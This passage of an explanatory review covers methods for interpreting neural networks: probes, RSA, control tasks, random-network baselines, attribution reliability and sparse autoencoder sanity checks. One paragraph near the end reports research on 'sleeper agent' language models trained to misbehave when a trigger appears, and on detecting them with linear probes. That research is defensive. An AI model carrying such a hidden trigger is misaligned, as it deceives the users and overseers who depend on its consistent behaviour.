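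The researchers checked whether speaker identity played this role by training classifiers to recognise the speaker from how often each code occurred. In the image-matching model, layer 1 contained the most speaker information, especially with large codebooks, and layer 3 had almost none. This fits the relatively low RSA scores for layer 1 and its large codebooks. Speaker identity doesn't explain why untrained networks scored so badly there, because their layer 1 contained less speaker information than it did after training. Some other unrelated information would have to be responsible.

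Higy and colleagues conclude that RSA better indicates how exactly two representations match, while classifiers and NMI better measure how much information can be extracted. They propose confirming this in future work with hand-made representations of known purity.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a similar experiment with learned representations. A small network learned to classify its inputs by two features, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that requires a more complex calculation. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. According to RSA, the network was very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. A feature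 can therefore have a low RSA score even when the network has learned it reliably and uses it.

### Another look at the 2020 gap

Purity is a second possible explanation for part of the 2020 result. Activations in an untrained recurrent network may contain phoneme information mixed with a lot of other information. A local classifier can still extract it, so training the network improves the classifier's score only a little. The global RSA score improves more if training makes phonemes a larger part of what the activations represent. This gap could arise even if training removed speaker information without adding any phoneme information.

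This can't be the whole explanation, because the global classifier in the 2020 study also clearly separated trained from untrained networks, and classifiers can ignore unrelated information. The more plausible reason for that result is still the one Chrupała and colleagues gave, that averaging over time cancels out most of the untrained activations.

Trained classifiers can be more sensitive to learning than RSA and other measures that require no training. In *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025), de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues from Amsterdam, Tilburg and Nijmegen compared wav2vec 2.0 models trained on Dutch, on English and on 23 languages. Classifiers identified Dutch speech sounds more accurately from the Dutch model, but ABX showed this advantage less clearly. The researchers suggest that the language-specific information occupies a small part of the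 activations, which a classifier can isolate but which has little effect on overall distances.

An independent test, in which the models were further trained to transcribe Dutch, supported the classifier results. The Dutch model had a word error rate of 10.4% on held-out recordings, compared with 12.7% for the multilingual model and 21.5% for the English one.

Researchers can also reduce unrelated variation before the analysis. In their 2026 study of Dutch models, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used recordings of a single speaker, so differences between voices could not affect the scores. For phonemes and other categories, they fitted a projection that separates the categories as well as possible, then measured how tightly each category clustered. Like RSA-regress, this method combines a trained step with a distance-based measure.

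### Testing attribution methods

The group has since tested feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. For a spoken command, an attribution method might highlight the moment when the speaker says "lights". In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues tested whether such methods are reliable, meaning that they give the same result under similar conditions. They didn't test whether the results are correct, which they call validity, because they reasoned that an unreliable method isn't worth testing further.

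1. They trained wav2vec 2.0 further to recognise a speaker's gender, to identify one of 40 speakers, and to classify the action, object and location in a spoken command. They did this nine times for each task, with different random seeds. Average accuracy was at least 99%.
2. They applied four attribution methods. Saliency and Integrated Gradients use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. LIME and Feature Ablation replace parts of the recording with silence and observe how the output changes.
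3. For each recording, they took the 20% of the input with the highest scores and calculated how much of it two runs had in common. Nine runs make 36 pairs.

If two runs each select 20 of 100 time steps and have 12 in common, their agreement is 0.6. Random selection would give about 0.2.

Agreement was mostly low. Integrated Gradients was generally the most reliable method, but even its agreement stayed below 0.5 on most tasks, and LIME was often barely better than chance. Averaging the scores over each word did not help. Agreement was acceptable only when the researchers silenced entire words, and only for spoken commands. Commands depend on a few specific words, whereas clues to a speaker's gender or identity occur throughout an utterance.

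The test assumes that nine networks with nearly the same accuracy rely on the same parts of the input. If there are many clues to a speaker's identity, different runs may use different ones, and a correct attribution method would then show disagreement. On the few recordings that at least one run got wrong, agreement between the runs' answers ranged from 0.36 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Shen and colleagues considered this level of agreement sufficient because errors were so rare. Low agreement between explanations still shows that an explanation from one run may not hold for the next, but the attribution method is not necessarily at fault.

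Testing whether a method is valid requires cases where the right answer is known. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), by Hosein Mohebbi, Willem Zuidema, Chrupała and Alishahi, used grammatical agreement to provide them. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", only "pictures" determines that the verb is "do" rather than "does". BERT predicted the right form in 96% of the test sentences, so a valid method should highlight the word that determines the verb form.

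Attention weights, which control how strongly a Transformer combines information from different words, highlighted the decisive word less than random scores did. Mohebbi and colleagues' own method, Value Zeroing, did better. It blocks what one word contributes to the others within a layer and measures how much the layer's output changes.

They also compared each method with a probe for singular and plural, layer by layer. The correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing and −0.96 for a common gradient method. This is weaker evidence than the first test, because the probe's score rises steadily over BERT's 12 layers and any measure that also rises with depth will correlate with it. In a third test, they blanked out words one at a time and recorded how much BERT's confidence in the correct verb fell. Value Zeroing matched these effects best, but the correlation was only 0.26. They recommend evaluating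 such methods on controlled tasks where researchers have strong prior expectations, as Chrupała and Alishahi had done with arithmetic.

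## The wider debate: what a successful probe proves

When a probe predicts phonemes accurately from a layer, researchers may want to draw several different conclusions. Each needs its own test.

| Question | Usual test |
|---|---|
| Did the probe learn the task by itself? | Train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels |
| Did training put the information there? | Probe an untrained copy of the target model |
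| Does the model use the information? | Change the activations and see whether the output changes |

Most of the papers in this debate studied networks that process text, but their arguments apply to speech models too.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network that represents each word in the context of its sentence. The real task was to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word has. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Nothing ELMo learned about grammar helps predict these tags. The probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise the tag.

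Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units, a common size, could also learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is a popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

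Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers with a random baseline, using the linear probe.

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe was much worse at memorising arbitrary tags from layer 2 than from the baseline, so the identity of each word must be harder to read in layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied on something else there, which ELMo had learned from context. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because it barely beats the baseline. The baseline was only partly random, because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the recurrent network above them.

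Chrupała and Alishahi had warned in the same year that a regression may use different information in a trained network than in an untrained one. The ELMo result is probably an example of this.

### How much information a representation can hold

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which a representation *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

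*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest error gives the closest bound, however complex it is.

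This definition has an awkward consequence:

1. Processing can destroy information but cannot create it, so the activations for a sentence contain no more information about its tags than the sentence does.
2. Activations are long lists of real numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce the same ones. In principle, someone could work back from the activations to the sentence.
3. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence.

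This argument also holds for an untrained network with random weights, provided that different inputs produce different activations. An ideal probe with unlimited data would score the same on a trained network and its untrained copy, so any gap between their scores in practice must come from the limits of real probes.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores the tag of every word in the training data and guesses the most common tag for the rest. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is an ordinary part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, since a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has only one control tag. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.0 on ELMo's layer 2, compared with 97.1 on the random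 baseline. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the linear probe's results show at most that ELMo makes the information more accessible.

One reply is that probes are meant to measure accessibility. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. In their own experiments on 11 languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. Yet in Turkish, the best probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. BERT did better in only five languages. With limited training data, even carefully tuned probes could not extract everything, so the results depended partly on how accessible the information was.

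Higy and colleagues similarly described classifiers in 2021 as a measure of how much information can be extracted. Using a linear probe is a rough way to define what is "easy" to extract. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a more exact definition in 2020. Their definition combines a probe's accuracy and complexity in one score, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A property counts as better encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

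If probes measure ease of extraction, the untrained baseline is still useful despite the information-theoretic argument, because it shows whether training made phonemes easier for a particular kind of probe to extract. The baseline doesn't separate what the probe itself learns from what the network provides, as the ELMo case illustrates.

### Encoded and used information

An untrained baseline also does not show whether the model uses the information. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed that models encode properties that are not needed for their task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as evidence that probes detect what is encoded rather than what is used. A network that matches images to speech could likewise encode phonemes in an easily decoded form without using them to find the right image.

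To test for use, researchers have to intervene. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues showed that a trained probe could serve to change a network's behaviour. Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed amnesic probing in 2021, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's performance changes. Barez and colleagues give the calculation for a property with two values. If **h** is the list of activations and **w** the weights of a linear probe, the edited activations are:

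**h**′ = **h** − ((**h** · **w**) / (**w** · **w**)) **w**

For example, if **h** = (3, 4) and **w** = (1, 1), then **h** · **w** = 7 and **w** · **w** = 2, so **h**′ = (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). This edit makes the probe's weighted sum 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish the two values. Other probes might still succeed, so researchers train a new one on the edited activations and repeat the procedure.

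If a model performs much worse after researchers remove the information that a probe found, that information probably contributed to the model's behaviour. If performance doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, because a second copy may remain elsewhere. A drop in performance can also be misleading, because the removal may damage other information. In a complementary test called activation patching, researchers copy the part of the activations that the probe reads from the model's run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

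Evidence that a model acts on the exact signal a probe reads matters less when researchers only need a detector. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. A linear probe distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

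### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Probes can only find properties that researchers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction by learning a large set of features from the activations themselves. They rewrite each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of these features. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is active and try to say what it represents.

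Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained baseline to this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

1. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained models and of several randomised versions. Each autoencoder could use 32 features at a time.
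2. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model read texts in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it.
3. The language model then saw new examples with certain words marked. Using only the description, it had to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The AUROC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised networks scored lower in the smallest. As another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new noise every time the word occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. The interpretability score therefore depends on some consistent structure in the input, but in large models it is weak evidence that the network has learned anything.

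The features themselves did differ between the trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not increase, so many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe, which may explain its high score.

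In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead and left the language model intact. Their test is more like a control task, because it measures how much the tool can achieve without learning the right features. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each feature adds to the activations. They fixed one or the other at random values. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

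The mild version nearly matched fully trained autoencoders. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, one type of autoencoder had an average interpretability score of 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 in the mild version. The score is how accurately a language model predicts, from a feature's description, which texts activate the feature. But a limit of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that starts out unrelated to a real feature can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in a space of this size usually have a cosine close to 0.

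The strictly random versions are therefore the more informative comparison, and their results were mixed. When the single best feature was used to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, an autoencoder with a random decoder and a fully trained one both scored 0.70. Reconstruction got worse in another type of autoencoder, where the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So some common benchmarks, but not all, can barely detect whether an autoencoder has learned its directions.

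Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, much as Chrupała and Alishahi had used arithmetic to get a known structure. When some features were far more common than others, as in real data, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Choosing the right random comparison

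In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance matches. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmon" for any explanation that an analysis produces from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, such as a random network.

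Their remedy is a significance test. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* randomised copies, then calculate:

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies scores as high, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If nine do, it is 10/101, or about 0.10. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

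Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 100 randomised copies. They first trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the average of each text's activations. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the randomised copies at any layer. The experiment used only 1,000 texts, so it does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and the trained network's advantage did grow towards the later layers. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the word vectors and survives random processing.

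The result depends on what researchers randomise. In their Pythia experiment on the locations of places, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude on their own, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. Comparing the trained network with this baseline isolates what the trained layers add. If everything were randomised, the difference would also include what the word vectors had learned. Researchers can also use partly trained networks or a random rotation of the activations. A rotation can test claims about individual activations, but it can't test RSA because it leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

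Heap and colleagues found that networks with new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones resembled the trained models more closely than networks with Pythia's actual starting weights did. They also point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which may preserve or amplify structure in the text. A sparse autoencoder that finds interpretable features in such a network might therefore be describing this computation correctly. The same defence applies to the local classifier's high scores on untrained speech networks.

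Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead salmons "a low bar". An explanation that passes the test may still be one of several incompatible explanations that fit the trained network equally well. For instance, the global scores in the 2020 experiment are equally consistent with a layer that recognises whole words and one that represents phonemes.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks, simple probes, comparisons with random representations and causal tests. They consider probing most useful for generating hypotheses. They do not count how many papers follow this advice, and researchers still choose different checks.

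Mehrafarin and Konstas used control tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They had two language models solve problems step by step, then copied activations from this reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. A linear probe predicted which copies would lead to the correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

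Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two control tasks to test for this. One gives all activations at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. For LLaMA, the probe's AUROC was 0.22 and 0.28 higher on the real task than on these controls, so the probe detected more than position.

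They also intervened on the model by calculating a direction for each question from the activations of its successful and failed attempts, then turning the model's activations towards that direction before the model answered. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, although finding these directions required knowing the correct answers. A direction averaged over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46%. Even if a probe can detect a pattern across many questions, researchers may therefore not be able to use it to control the model.

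Recent speech studies have used other baselines. De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared their Dutch models with one trained on non-speech sounds, and Tanibata and colleagues probed models after only 100 training steps. Both comparisons are meant to show what training added, as were the untrained networks in the 2020 study.

The 2020 speech experiment was one of several sources for such baselines. Higy and colleagues followed its recommendations in 2021, but that study came from the same group. Méloux and colleagues credit the idea of testing against random networks to other probing papers, including one from 2018 by Alexis Conneau and colleagues. Heap and colleagues cite Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who had shown that visual explanations of image classifiers can look plausible even after the network's weights have been randomised.
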